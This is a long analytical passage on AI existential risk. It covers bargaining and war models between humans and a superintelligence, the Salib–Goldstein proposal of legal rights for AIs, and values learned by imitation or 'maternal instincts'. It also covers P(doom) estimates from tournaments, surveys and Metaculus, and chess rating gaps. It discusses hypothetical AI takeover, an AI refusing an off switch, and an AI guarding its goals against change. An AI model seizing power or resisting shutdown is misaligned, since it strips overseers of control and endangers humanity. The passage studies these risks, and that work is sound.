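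In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein are more hopeful about human work. They think people may stay better than AIs at some valuable tasks for a while, and that even afterwards an AI's time may be too valuable to spend on lesser tasks, which it would leave to people. This could well hold while chips are scarce and nobody can quickly turn farmland into computing power, but it would end once an AI could convert what people consume into more of itself. People could also sell the resources they own, though Salib and Goldstein admit that this helps only until those resources are gone.

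If the cook owns land that the AI can't take, though, she can live on the rent however bad her cooking is. Robin Hanson has pointed out that people don't murder rich pensioners for their money, though many pensioners could hardly defend themselves. The case for coexistence through trade therefore depends mostly on humans owning property, and on the AI having a reason to leave that property alone when it has the power to seize it.

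### Why fight when you could settle?

War destroys things that both sides want. If they could agree on how a war would end, they could divide those things accordingly without fighting. Most conflicts end without violence, and in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) the political scientist James Fearon asked why some rational opponents fight anyway.

Suppose, in his model, that everything in dispute is worth 1. The AI would win a war with probability p and take all of it, and each side would lose 0.1 from the fighting, whoever wins. The AI can then expect p − 0.1 from a war, and humans 1 − p − 0.1. The AI prefers any share above p − 0.1 to fighting. Humans prefer peace as long as the AI's share is below p + 0.1, because they keep the rest. So if p is 0.6, any division that gives the AI between 0.5 and 0.7 is better for both sides than war.

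A settlement requires humans and the AI to roughly agree on p, the AI's chance of winning a conflict. Suppose each side would lose 0.1 of what is at stake by fighting, and humans believe p is 0.6 but the AI knows it is 0.9. Humans will let the AI have at most 0.7, and the AI won't accept less than 0.8, so no offer satisfies both. With these losses, the two sides can't settle if the AI's estimate of p is more than 0.2 above the humans' estimate.

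Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), applied the model to AIs of roughly human ability and found disagreement of this kind unusually likely. States can learn about each other from past wars and by counting tanks, but nobody has fought an AI. An AI's score on a multiple-choice test is little help in predicting how it would do in a war, and nobody knows how well weapons designed for people would work against software. People may also refuse to believe that an AI could be anything but a docile servant, in which case they would put their chance of victory at 100% and see no reason to negotiate. The AI could try to correct them, but they might not believe it, because both sides have a reason to bluff.

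Even with perfect information, the bargain gets worse for humans as the AI gets stronger. The AI will never settle for less than it expects from war, so the most that humans can keep is 1 − p plus the AI's cost of fighting:

| AI's chance of winning | AI's cost of fighting | Most that humans can keep |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.11 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.002 |

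In the last row, the losses from fighting also fall, since a much stronger side usually loses less in winning. Goldstein accepts that the model stops being useful when the gap in power is this large, because the stronger side may not negotiate at all, just as people don't negotiate with ants.

A very small share might still be enough. If the whole solar system is in dispute, 0.002 of the Sun's output is more than four million times what reaches Earth. Humanity could survive on extremely unfavourable terms, as long as the AI would lose more by fighting than the few parts in ten billion of the Sun's output it would gain by taking Earth's sunlight. But if Christiano is right that an advanced civilisation could guard against us with less than a trillionth of its resources, we might be unable to inflict even that small a loss.

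### A promise that the AI can't make

The model so far has only one round, so it doesn't account for AIs getting stronger over time. Suppose the two sides are dividing ten years of output, worth one unit a year. The AI's chance of winning a war is 0.6 in the first year and 0.95 from the second year on. If there is a war, each side loses an amount equal to a tenth of the remaining output.

If humans fight at once, they can expect 0.4 × 10 − 1, or 3 units. If they wait a year, the AI can expect 0.95 × 9 − 0.9, or 7.65 units, from fighting over the remaining nine, so it will leave humans at most 1.35. Even if the AI gives them the whole unit from the first year, they end up with at most 2.35. Humans therefore do better by attacking immediately, and the two sides fight even though both know the odds exactly.

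Humans and the AI would both gain from a lasting promise. If humans could keep 35 per cent of every year's output, they would get 3.5 units and the AI 6.5, compared with 3 and 5 from a war. But a year later, the AI would get only 5.85 of the remaining nine units by keeping its promise, and 7.65 by fighting. The AI may be sincere when it makes the promise, but it can't bind the stronger system that it will become.

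Goldstein thinks some obvious compromises would make this worse, because they shift power from one side to the other. Letting an AI improve itself a little would weaken people's position in the next negotiation, and accepting an off switch would weaken the AI's. He suggests capping the growth of AI capabilities. He also cites later work by Fearon, which found that rational opponents can sometimes keep adjusting a bargain if power shifts gradually, so sudden jumps may be the most dangerous. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* similarly argues that a country might attack a rival before the rival finishes building a superintelligence.

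### Contracts with machines

Salib and Goldstein think that law could supply some of the missing trust. Under present law an AI is property. Its owner may alter or delete it, and has good reason to if its goals turn out to be wrong. An AI that expects this has little to lose by rebelling, so threatening it with punishment doesn't do much. Salib and Goldstein represent the situation with these payoffs, where the first number in each pair goes to the side named on the left:

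| | Attack | Ignore |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| Ignore | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so each ends up with 1,000 when it could have had 3,000. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The two sides can't escape it by signing a contract not to attack, because no court would be left to enforce the contract after an attack.

Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs make ordinary contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations already can. An AI might invent a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use as it liked, and a court can enforce a deal of that size. In their model, each side gains 3 points from every such exchange, while a successful attack gives the AI 5,000 points but ends all future trade. An AI that expects at least 1,667 more exchanges therefore gains more by trading than by attacking. The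 AI would then have something to lose, so legal penalties could begin to deter it.

They leave out discounting, the possibility that later gains are worth less than earlier ones, and say that including it would generally just require more exchanges. That is true only if the discount is tiny. Suppose each exchange has a one in a thousand chance of being the last. The two sides can then expect about 1,000 exchanges, worth 3,000 points in all, which is less than 5,000 however patient they are. With these numbers, trade wins only if the chance of its ending is below 0.06 per cent at each exchange. An AI that expected to stop needing people would also expect the trade to end.

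Mutual attack also remains possible in the final model. A side that expects an attack gets 1,000 points by attacking and nothing by trading, so peace depends on each side trusting the other to want it. Legal rights could help by giving both sides an obvious arrangement to settle on.

Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade makes people more peaceful. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have had less conflict between the two groups. In a randomised trial, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. Among studies of countries, about twice as many link trade with peace as with conflict. This is good evidence about people, but weaker evidence about an AI, which might not need people and could multiply by buying more computers.

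They propose legal rights for "moderate-power" AIs, which would run a real risk by fighting humanity, and don't claim that the same reasoning applies to every AI. They set aside the case of an AI that could reliably overpower humanity and might need nothing from people, though they think some superintelligences could have reasons to trade for a long time. Legal rights therefore look more useful for keeping people safe until a superintelligence exists than for restraining it afterwards.

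A related argument supposes that there are many superintelligences of different strengths, and that each might worry about becoming weak one day. An AI that helped to rob humanity would set a precedent that a stronger AI could use against it, so perhaps they would all respect everyone's property, including ours. But the AIs could agree on a rule that protects only AIs, just as farmers respect one another's property rights while treating cows as property.

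### Values learned from people

A superintelligence might neither need nor want to kill people. In 2023 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson said that the orthogonality thesis matters in its practical version, which concerns the goals that AIs are likely to get from modern training on human writing. He accepted that a machine could master moral philosophy without caring about it, but denied that we should assume it would.

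If developers train an advanced AI only to imitate a human, all of the training pushes it towards being indistinguishable from one. *Imitation learning is probably existentially safe* argues that this target is safe, and that anyone who expects such training to end in extinction must give a plausible account of every step that would lead there.

This is a strong argument about imitation, but developers also reward systems for getting answers right and finishing tasks, whether or not a person would have done so in the same way. A system far more capable than human civilisation would probably have gained much of its ability from such rewards. Imitation may give it a human character, but further training could still change that character.

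Giving an AI a human character isn't perfectly reassuring either. People have written down their cruelty as well as their kindness, and few have ever held power over everyone else. A participant in the *Cosmopolitan values* discussion asked why an AI that inherited a trillionth of our kindness wouldn't also inherit a trillionth of our enjoyment of our enemies' suffering. Christiano replied that he was only disputing the claim that AIs would be indifferent, and that an AI might well care about people in ways they wouldn't like.

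He did think AIs had at least as good a chance of becoming kind as humans had. Kindness towards strangers evolved in humans without anyone trying to produce it, whereas developers train AIs in a setting that rewards kindness to people. The counterargument he took most seriously was that evolution shaped human kindness before humans were clever enough to see when it put them at a disadvantage, while developers go on training an AI as it gets smarter. But he thought this further training would remove kindness only if being kind made the AI do worse in it.

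### Maternal instincts

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, would rather have developers deliberately build concern for people into AI. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he argued that people won't be able to keep a much smarter AI submissive. The only example he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother. So he wanted researchers to give AIs something like maternal instincts, though he admitted he didn't know how.

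The proposal has one advantage over rules and restraints. A clever system has a reason to get round a rule that stops it doing what it wants. But an AI that had the maternal instinct would try to preserve it through later improvements, just as a mother who loves her child wouldn't want a pill that would make her stop. An AI's tendency to protect its goals, which makes a badly trained one so dangerous, would then work in humanity's favour.

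Yudkowsky had already complained in 2024 about people who answer him by saying that superintelligences will love us like parents. Hinton doesn't say this will happen by itself, so his proposal describes what success would look like but doesn't explain how to achieve it, which is the difficult part. Soares makes much the same point when discussing horses. He says an AI that liked having people around wouldn't kill them, but nobody knows how to make one like that.

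Evolution selected for maternal care over a very long time, because mothers who neglected their children left fewer descendants. Some mothers are still a danger to their children. Human society survives these exceptions because each mother has power over only a few children. If a single superintelligence had power over everyone, humanity's survival would depend on that one system being safe.

A baby also controls very little. It can get its mother out of bed, but she decides where it lives and what it eats, and she will stop it doing dangerous things however loudly it objects. That is fine for a baby because it will grow up, but if humanity never catches up with its AIs, it would stay dependent on them permanently. This would still be coexistence, and far better than extinction, but some people would hate it.

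### Does intelligence bring benevolence?

The most optimistic view is that a sufficiently intelligent AI will work out how to behave well without anyone building in good values. People seem to become less cruel as they learn more about those they hurt, and many societies have given up practices their ancestors defended, such as slavery. A superintelligence might continue in the same direction and reach moral conclusions that we would recognise as better than our own.

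Moral truths could protect us only if they exist, an AI can discover them by thinking, they motivate it, and they favour keeping humanity alive. Many philosophers accept moral truths of some kind, but if the orthogonality thesis is right, knowing them needn't motivate an AI. Human moral progress may depend on sympathy people already had. For example, learning about animal suffering is more likely to change how someone treats animals if they already dislike suffering.

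Even an AI that became good might stop giving special weight to the creatures that happen to exist. One participant in the discussion of *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* thought that, after enough reflection, he would more likely than not care more about possible minds that seemed better to him than about those alive today. Christiano doubted that most people would change in this way, and expected them to keep a good deal of concern for existing beings. But he granted that some utilitarians might try to help humanity in a way that most humans would find as bad as murder. A superintelligence that wanted as much happiness as possible could conclude that the sunlight needed to sustain eight billion humans would produce more happiness if it were used to support other minds.

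## Whether a probability can be put on the outcome

People who know these arguments still give very different odds. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports that Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI at 99 per cent, while the computer scientist Yann LeCun considers it effectively zero. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of that chance.) Some observers conclude from this spread that nobody should give numbers.

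### Cowen's radical agnosticism

The economist Tyler Cowen took roughly that view in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (March 2023), posted on his blog Marginal Revolution about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. He argued that nobody is good at predicting the long-term or even medium-term results of a radical change in technology. The first printers had no real idea that printing would help make the scientific and industrial revolutions possible, or that it would also spread the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao and perhaps lead to the wars of religion. Nobody foresaw the final effects of fire or fossil fuels either.

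Cowen recommends "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario for AI as unlikely. He calls extinction "a distant possibility, just like every other future" that people might imagine.

He also explains why thoughtful people might come to believe otherwise. Destruction is easier than creation, and easier to describe. A story in which everyone dies can be very short, but a story in which billions of people and their institutions adjust to AI has too many parts for anyone to tell convincingly. So the longer someone reasons about the future from scratch, the more likely disaster will seem, whether or not it is likely. I think this is the best part of his case, because this bias could mislead people who make no obvious mistake at any step.

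Cowen's historical examples are weaker. Like Wolfram's comparison with nature, they can come only from a species that survived. They also show mainly that people fail to predict particular consequences, whereas many different scenarios could lead to extinction. Suppose someone describes 200 detailed futures and gives each a probability of half a per cent, and everyone dies in 60 of them. Each future is very unlikely, as Cowen says, but the chance of extinction is 30 per cent. To keep that total low, he needs a reason to think that few of the futures end in extinction, and agnosticism doesn't provide one.

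### Not knowing is not a reason to feel safe

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. He accused Cowen of arguing that because nobody can predict anything about AI, it will be fine. Alexander asked readers to imagine astronomers spotting a hundred-mile-long alien starship on its way to Earth. Nobody would know what was going to happen, he argued, but that would not be a reason to relax.

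Cowen might answer that things very rarely kill all of humanity, so anyone who predicts it needs strong evidence. There have been perhaps a hundred major inventions since agriculture, and none of them did. Alexander countered that about a dozen times, one human-like species has produced a more intelligent one, and the successor has wiped out its predecessor every time. The risk is near zero if estimated from the inventions and near 100 per cent if estimated from the species, though theMORE intelligent species may in some cases have evolved from the whole of the earlier one, which makes the second estimate less reliable. Alexander didn't rely on either list, and deciding which to use takes as much argument as the original question.

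Alexander and Cowen are closer than the tone of their exchange suggests. Alexander put the chance of extinction at 33 per cent, so he thought humanity would probably survive, and he accepted that AI might turn out wonderfully. Cowen expected a large absolute amount of harmful disruption, and he supported alignment work and had funded some of it. They disagree mainly about whether "distant possibility" is an adequate answer. Alexander complained that the phrase could mean 1 per cent or 33 per cent, and that it lets Cowen avoid defending either.

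Cowen isn't consistently agnostic either. He wrote that the good from AI would considerably outweigh the bad, which is a forecast about the long-run effects of a radical technology.

### Why an even split doesn't help

Someone who knows nothing about a question might give every possible answer the same probability. Alexander recommends something like this for complete ignorance. He thinks people asked whether "bloxors are greeblic", which uses made-up words, should answer 50 per cent.

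The trouble is that the answer depends on how someone lists the possibilities:

| List of outcomes | Equal share for each | Chance that humanity is destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Coexistence; destruction | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Coexistence as partners; as pets; as creatures the AI ignores; destruction | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Coexistence; destruction by war; by disease; by loss of habitat | 1/4 | 3/4 |

A person using the second list knows no more than a person using the first, but her estimate of the risk to humanity is half as high only because she has described survival in more detail.

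Alexander made this point about the starship. The aliens might be peaceful, or long dead, or missionaries, or only stopping to buy uranium. If someone lists a hundred such possibilities and the aliens kill everyone in one of them, they can't conclude that the risk is 1 per cent, because nothing makes the hundred equally likely. But the same objection applies to Alexander's rule for nonsense sentences, since "yes or no" is also only one way of dividing up the possibilities. He says he reached his 33 per cent for AI by thinking about the question for a long time, so that figure doesn't come from the rule.

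Giving each outcome an equal probability makes sense for a die because its six faces are physically alike. Nobody has found a similar symmetry among the possible futures with a superintelligence. Thorstad illustrated the same difficulty with counting an AI's possible end states by adding ten kinds of sheep to the list.

### No similar cases, no theory, no record

If a forecaster can't justify an even split between the outcomes, the number needs some other basis. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor looked for one and found none that they thought a government should act on. They argue that a state should be able to justify burdensome restrictions to the people affected, and an expert's guess of 10 per cent does little to justify them. They don't object in principle to giving probabilities for unique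 events.

Most estimates of risk come from past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers, who form a reference class. There is never a single correct reference class, but for car insurance the choice might change the estimate by only 20 per cent. For extinction by AI, suggested reference classes include animal extinctions, the industrial revolution, and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these is informative about whether people will build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

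A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. No asteroid has ever destroyed a civilisation, but astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to how often large ones happen. Physicists can estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin the world's harvests. Together, these give a reasonable probability of such a disaster. AI researchers have no tested theory that connects how people train a superintelligence with what happens to humanity afterwards.

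The remaining basis for a probability is a forecaster's judgement. People often trust a forecaster who can't explain her reasoning if she has usually been right, but a good record at predicting elections wouldn't make anyone believe her if she announced that aliens were about to land. Narayanan and Kapoor add a mathematical problem. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never reports a probability below 1 per cent and so exaggerates tiny risks. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent, it would take about a hundred million forecasts under one standard scoring method, and about a trillion under another, to show that the other forecaster is better. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody can detect a forecaster's habit of overestimating very small risks.

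This conclusion is too strong. The numbers are so large because the two forecasters disagree about only one event in a hundred. A test that used only rare events would be much quicker. Suppose one forecaster gives a 1 per cent chance to each of 300 unrelated disasters, another gives each a chance of one in a million, and none of them happens. If the first were right, the chance of seeing no disasters would be about 5 per cent (0.99³⁰⁰), so the result would already be evidence against her forecasts. The main difficulty is that someone who judges floods and coups well may have no particular skill at judging AI.

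Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that published estimates are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. One common scoring method gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who gives zero probability to an event that then happens, which encourages forecasters to guess too high. Narayanan and Kapoor leave aside the reasons why estimates might be too low, because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict AI. That may be a reasonable rule for governments, but it doesn't affect how large the risk is.

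### Building an estimate by multiplication

A large question may be easier to answer in parts. The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from an argument with two premises. The first is that AI systems will become extremely powerful. The second is that if they do, they will destroy humanity. If humanity survives, at least one premise must be false, and they describe two ways for each to fail:

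- Scientific obstacles stop AI from becoming powerful enough.
- Humanity bans the research that would make it powerful enough.
- Powerful AIs have goals that keep them from destroying humanity.
- People can reliably detect and disable any AI that wants to.

They treat these as four layers of protection, and humanity is lost only if all four fail. The chance of that is

P(science doesn't stop it) × P(no ban, given that) × P(bad goals, given both) × P(oversight fails, given all three)

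If each of the four layers fails half the time, the probability that all four fail is 0.5⁴, or about 6 per cent. If each fails nine times in ten, it is 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent. On a very optimistic estimate that each fails one time in ten, it is 0.1⁴, or one in ten thousand. A ninefold difference in the estimate for each layer therefore produces a 6,561-fold difference in the result.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne think such extreme optimism is unjustified, and that more moderate views still imply a serious risk. For instance, someone who gives an even chance that scientific barriers or a ban will stop powerful AI has to be 90 per cent confident that at least one of the other two layers will work to get the risk of destruction down to 5 per cent. Their definition of "destruction" covers extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and a world where people can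 no longer make meaningful choices about their lives. Their figures also cover a few thousand years, so they aren't comparable with forecasts for this century.

Multiplying the layers' failure probabilities gives the right answer only if each is estimated on the assumption that the earlier layers have failed. Suppose safety is equally likely to be easy, in which case each of four layers fails one time in ten, or hard, in which case each fails nine times in ten. Each layer considered alone then fails half the time, and multiplying the four halves gives 6 per cent. But all four are likely to fail if safety is hard, so the true chance that they all fail is the average of 0.01 per cent in the easy case and 66 per cent in the hard case, which is about 33 per cent.

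Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, considers the uncertainty in each factor and reaches a more hopeful answer. His best estimate of the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI is about 1.6 per cent, and he thinks the real risk is more likely than not to be below 3 per cent. To see how this can happen with the four layers, suppose each layer is independently either strong, with a failure rate of one in ten, or weak, with a failure rate of nine in ten, and that both are equally likely. The average risk is still 6 per cent, but the risk is below 1 per cent in 11 of the 16 possible combinations. A few very bad combinations account for most of the average.

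Bates warns that averages mislead in such cases, which is true if the question is what kind of world people probably live in. But only one of the 16 combinations is real, and someone who doesn't know which one still faces a 6 per cent chance of destruction.

The estimate also depends on whether disaster or survival is split into steps. If disaster requires five things to happen, and each has an 80 per cent chance given the ones before it, the risk of disaster is 0.8⁵, or 33 per cent. If survival requires five things with the same chances, the risk is 67 per cent. Every further step that someone thinks of lowers the first figure and raises the second. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne say they chose to examine survival stories because this makes sceptics explain how humanity would survive. But in their arithmetic, adding another way to survive can only reduce the risk.

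### The 2022 tournament and its sequel

The most careful attempt to collect such estimates is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 89 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and disease, and 80 "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of forecasting short-term questions. They first made forecasts alone, then debated them within their own group, and later with the other group. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which relies on the results, notes that participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

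The organisers paid for accuracy and for persuasive reasoning. They couldn't wait until 2100 to see who was right, so on the long-run questions they rewarded people for predicting one another's forecasts. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the overall medians, and Narayanan and Kapoor give those for AI:

| By 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
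| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Human extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% (AI experts only) |

The estimates varied widely around the medians. A quarter of the AI experts put the probability of extinction from AI at 12 per cent or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25 per cent or less. Few participants changed their minds, despite months of argument and financial rewards for persuading others. One participant, who had put the risk at 22 per cent, later suspected that others had been reluctant to go above 10 per cent because the question documents described estimates of about that size as pessimistic.

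In a follow-up study, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed especially strongly. The concerned group, all experts, gave a 20 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12 per cent. Together they looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers should most change their minds. Neither group moved much, and one of the best questions they found was expected to narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by only about one. The groups disagreed partly about how soon AI would do harm, as their forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance that AI would do humanity severe harm in that time, through extinction, a collapse in population or widespread misery, and the concerned group gave 40 per cent.

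*Why They Disagree* reached a similar diagnosis without bringing anyone together, by using language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast had said about AI and extinction. About 40 per cent of the basic disagreements were over what causes what, 26 per cent were over forecasts, and only 11 per cent were over values. Podcast guests are not a representative sample, but this suggests that better evidence could settle much of the dispute if it could be obtained in time.

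### Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys reach far more people than tournaments but require much less of each participant. In 2016 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 352 researchers who had published at two leading conferences. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) reports the results for advanced machine intelligence as a 10 per cent probability of a bad outcome and a 5 per cent probability of an extremely bad one, such as human extinction.

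*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes AI Impacts' 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents. The median probability they gave to an extremely bad outcome was again 5 per cent. Between 38 and 51 per cent of them, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

In the AI Impacts survey, researchers' answers depended on how the question was worded. Some gave the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, and their median was 5 per cent. Others gave the chance that this would happen because people couldn't control advanced AI, and their median was 10 per cent. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. This inconsistency suggests that the researchers had no settled view. Narayanan and Kapoor also note that critics have accused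 the survey of non-response bias, since people who answer may differ from those who don't.

Field surveyed 111 AI experts to find out why their estimates differ so much. Many knew little about the basic arguments over AI safety, and only about a fifth had heard of instrumental convergence. The experts who knew least about these arguments were also the least worried. Learning the arguments may make people worry, but people who already worry are also more likely to look them up.

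The Forecasting Research Institute runs LEAP, a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In its eighth round, in spring 2026, the median respondent gave an 80 per cent chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that, if it does arrive by then, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The definition requires AI to outdo nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical job, which is demanding but still well short of outdoing all of civilisation.

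Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* presents the ninth round, which included separate questions about a catastrophe that kills more than 10 per cent of the world's population from any cause and one that does so directly from AI. Forecasts of such an event are only limited evidence about extinction, because more than seven billion people could survive it.

These figures are also easy to misunderstand. In one early LEAP question, panellists predicted what share of the panel would eventually choose each of several descriptions of AI progress. The institute first reported the answers as if they were probabilities of those levels of progress. But someone may expect 30 per cent of her colleagues to pick a description without thinking that it has a 30 per cent chance of being right. After critics pointed this out, the institute revised *Introducing LEAP*.

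On the forecasting website Metaculus, the average forecast in March 2026 was a 5 per cent chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with AI contributing about 3 percentage points, according to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). The philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 estimate was one in six, with about 10 percentage points from AI. Both attribute more than half of the total risk to AI. Their agreement is some evidence for that share, but the two estimates may share sources and mistakes.

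### How earlier forecasts turned out

Nobody can check the extinction forecasts, but many of the 2022 tournament's 172 questions could be answered much sooner. By mid-2025 the answers to 38 questions about AI, weapons, energy and climate technology were known, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts performed about equally well overall.

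Both groups underestimated how quickly AI would improve. The superforecasters gave about a 2 per cent chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave about 9 per cent. Systems from two companies did it in July 2025. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* says recent benchmark results suggest that the median expert is still substantially underestimating progress.

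The experts were less wrong about the Olympiad, but that is little reason to prefer their higher figure for extinction. The Olympiad question was about capability, but extinction also depends on what AIs want and how people respond, and a mathematics medal doesn't tell us much about either. The institute found no clear link between accuracy on the short-term questions and people's views of the long-term risk, so we can't tell from the scores which side to believe.

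There is hardly any record of how accurate forecasts are over longer periods. The tournament's oldest scored forecasts covered about three years. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who helped organise the tournament, had earlier studied political experts for twenty years and found that their accuracy fell towards chance when they forecast about five years ahead.

Recent forecasters expected too little progress over three years, but many earlier predictions by individuals about AI and technology expected too much over decades. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams extended a law of acceleration that he had based partly on the growth of coal mining. He expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest (*Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini, 2025). Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine was more likely than not to exist before the end of the twentieth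 century. A handful of famous predictions can't establish how often forecasters err, however, because people remember the striking ones.

Fisher and Severini argue that long-range disagreement about AI depends less on technical facts than on how people think history works. Someone who sees history as a series of accelerating curves will interpret the latest AI results very differently from someone who expects every curve to flatten out. If they are right, more expertise in machine learning will do little to narrow the range of estimates.

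### Deciding anyway

Even a rough probability can matter when people decide whether to build these systems. *The Economics of p(doom)* asks how large a risk of extinction a planner who cared about everyone should accept in return for faster economic growth. For example, if what humanity stands to lose is worth fifty times the benefits it would give up by holding AI back, then holding back is worthwhile when it cuts the risk by more than about 2 percentage points. That could happen if the risk is 3 per cent, the AI experts' median, but not if it is the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent, because the whole risk is then less than 2 points.

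The calculation also depends on how much holding back would reduce the risk. If it removed only a tenth of a 3 per cent risk, it would no longer be worthwhile. The most useful forecasts therefore estimate how likely disaster is under a particular policy. Christiano gave one in a 2026 lecture series, printed in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026). He put the odds of an AI takeover at roughly even if developers simply took the fastest and easiest route. His own hope is that people will manage better than that, and he thinks they should probably slow down now. A takeover would not necessarily cause extinction, and he had earlier put the chance that one would kill billions at only about 50 per cent.

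Some people regard extinction as an almost infinite loss because it would also prevent all future lives. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this with Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal damnation is reason enough to believe in God. With a loss that large, any probability above zero justifies almost any sacrifice, so its size no longer matters. They would prefer governments to choose policies that do some good whatever the risk, and to reject restrictions on AI development, which they think are likely to increase the danger. A reader of their essay objected that this is itself a confident claim about existential risk. Policies ought to be worth having whether the risk is negligible or high.

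Cowen would go ahead with AI. He expected readers to ask whether he would board a plane without knowing if it could land, and answered that staying on the ground isn't an option. He argued that Americans' long period of relative calm is ending with or without AI, so they might as well get AI's benefits, including help with other dangers. He also thought that if America waited, China would lead instead, and he saw no prospect of international cooperation. These reasons are themselves predictions about politics, so they are uncertain too.

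Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, starts from similar ignorance and wants to pause. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), he puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50 per cent. He says the figure isn't precise and reflects how many fundamental debates about AI remain unresolved. He also bases it on what AIs may be able to do, what may motivate them and how people are likely to act. Without those grounds, it would be the even split again, and anyone could change it by listing the outcomes differently.

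Irving doesn't expect the debates to be settled until it is too late to change course, and he thinks that what people do in the next two to ten years will determine the outcome. On that view, waiting for a better probability estimate means letting development continue. A pause would keep the choice open for longer if all the countries and companies able to build such systems kept to it, but Cowen considered that cooperation impossible.

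## How far superior ability decides a contest

The forecast that a superintelligence would defeat humanity assumes that a large enough gap in ability decides the outcome. Nobody has observed a superintelligence compete with anyone, but there are good records of other unequal contests: board games against machines, wars between small forces and large ones, and the spread of humans into places where other animals lived. These records show roughly how much a gap in ability affects the outcome, and some of the ways the more capable side loses.

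### What a rating gap predicts

Chess players measure the gap with a rating system that the physicist Arpad Elo devised. If a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half, a player can expect to score

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

in each game, where the gap is the player's rating minus the opponent's.

| Gap in rating | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 35 | 0.55 |
| 200 | 0.76 |
| 400 | 0.91 |
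| 800 | 0.99 |

Each further 400 points of rating difference multiplies the stronger player's odds by ten. The best human players are rated a little above 2,800, and the best chess programs are rated above 3,500 on lists that compare programs with one another. The two scales aren't quite the same, but nobody now expects a human to win a match without a handicap.

A small gap in ability can also decide a contest if the contest goes on for long enough. In a game without draws, a player who wins 55 per cent of the time has about an 84 per cent chance of winning most of 101 games, and a 99.9 per cent chance of winning most of 1,001. If people and AIs competed for money and influence through thousands of separate deals, a slight advantage for the AIs could therefore be enough to decide the outcome, but it would leave the odds of a single attempt to seize power close to even.

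Elo ratings only summarise past results in one game with fixed rules. Humanity and a superintelligence have no past results, so nobody can say whether the gap between them would be 35 points or 3,500. Players in an ordinary chess game also start with equal forces, whereas humanity would start with nearly all the land, factories and weapons.

### Playing without a queen

Handicap games come closer to that situation. In chess they are called odds games, and the stronger player starts with a piece missing. Volunteers have adapted the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero to play them, and the grandmaster Larry Kaufman runs these versions on his home computers.

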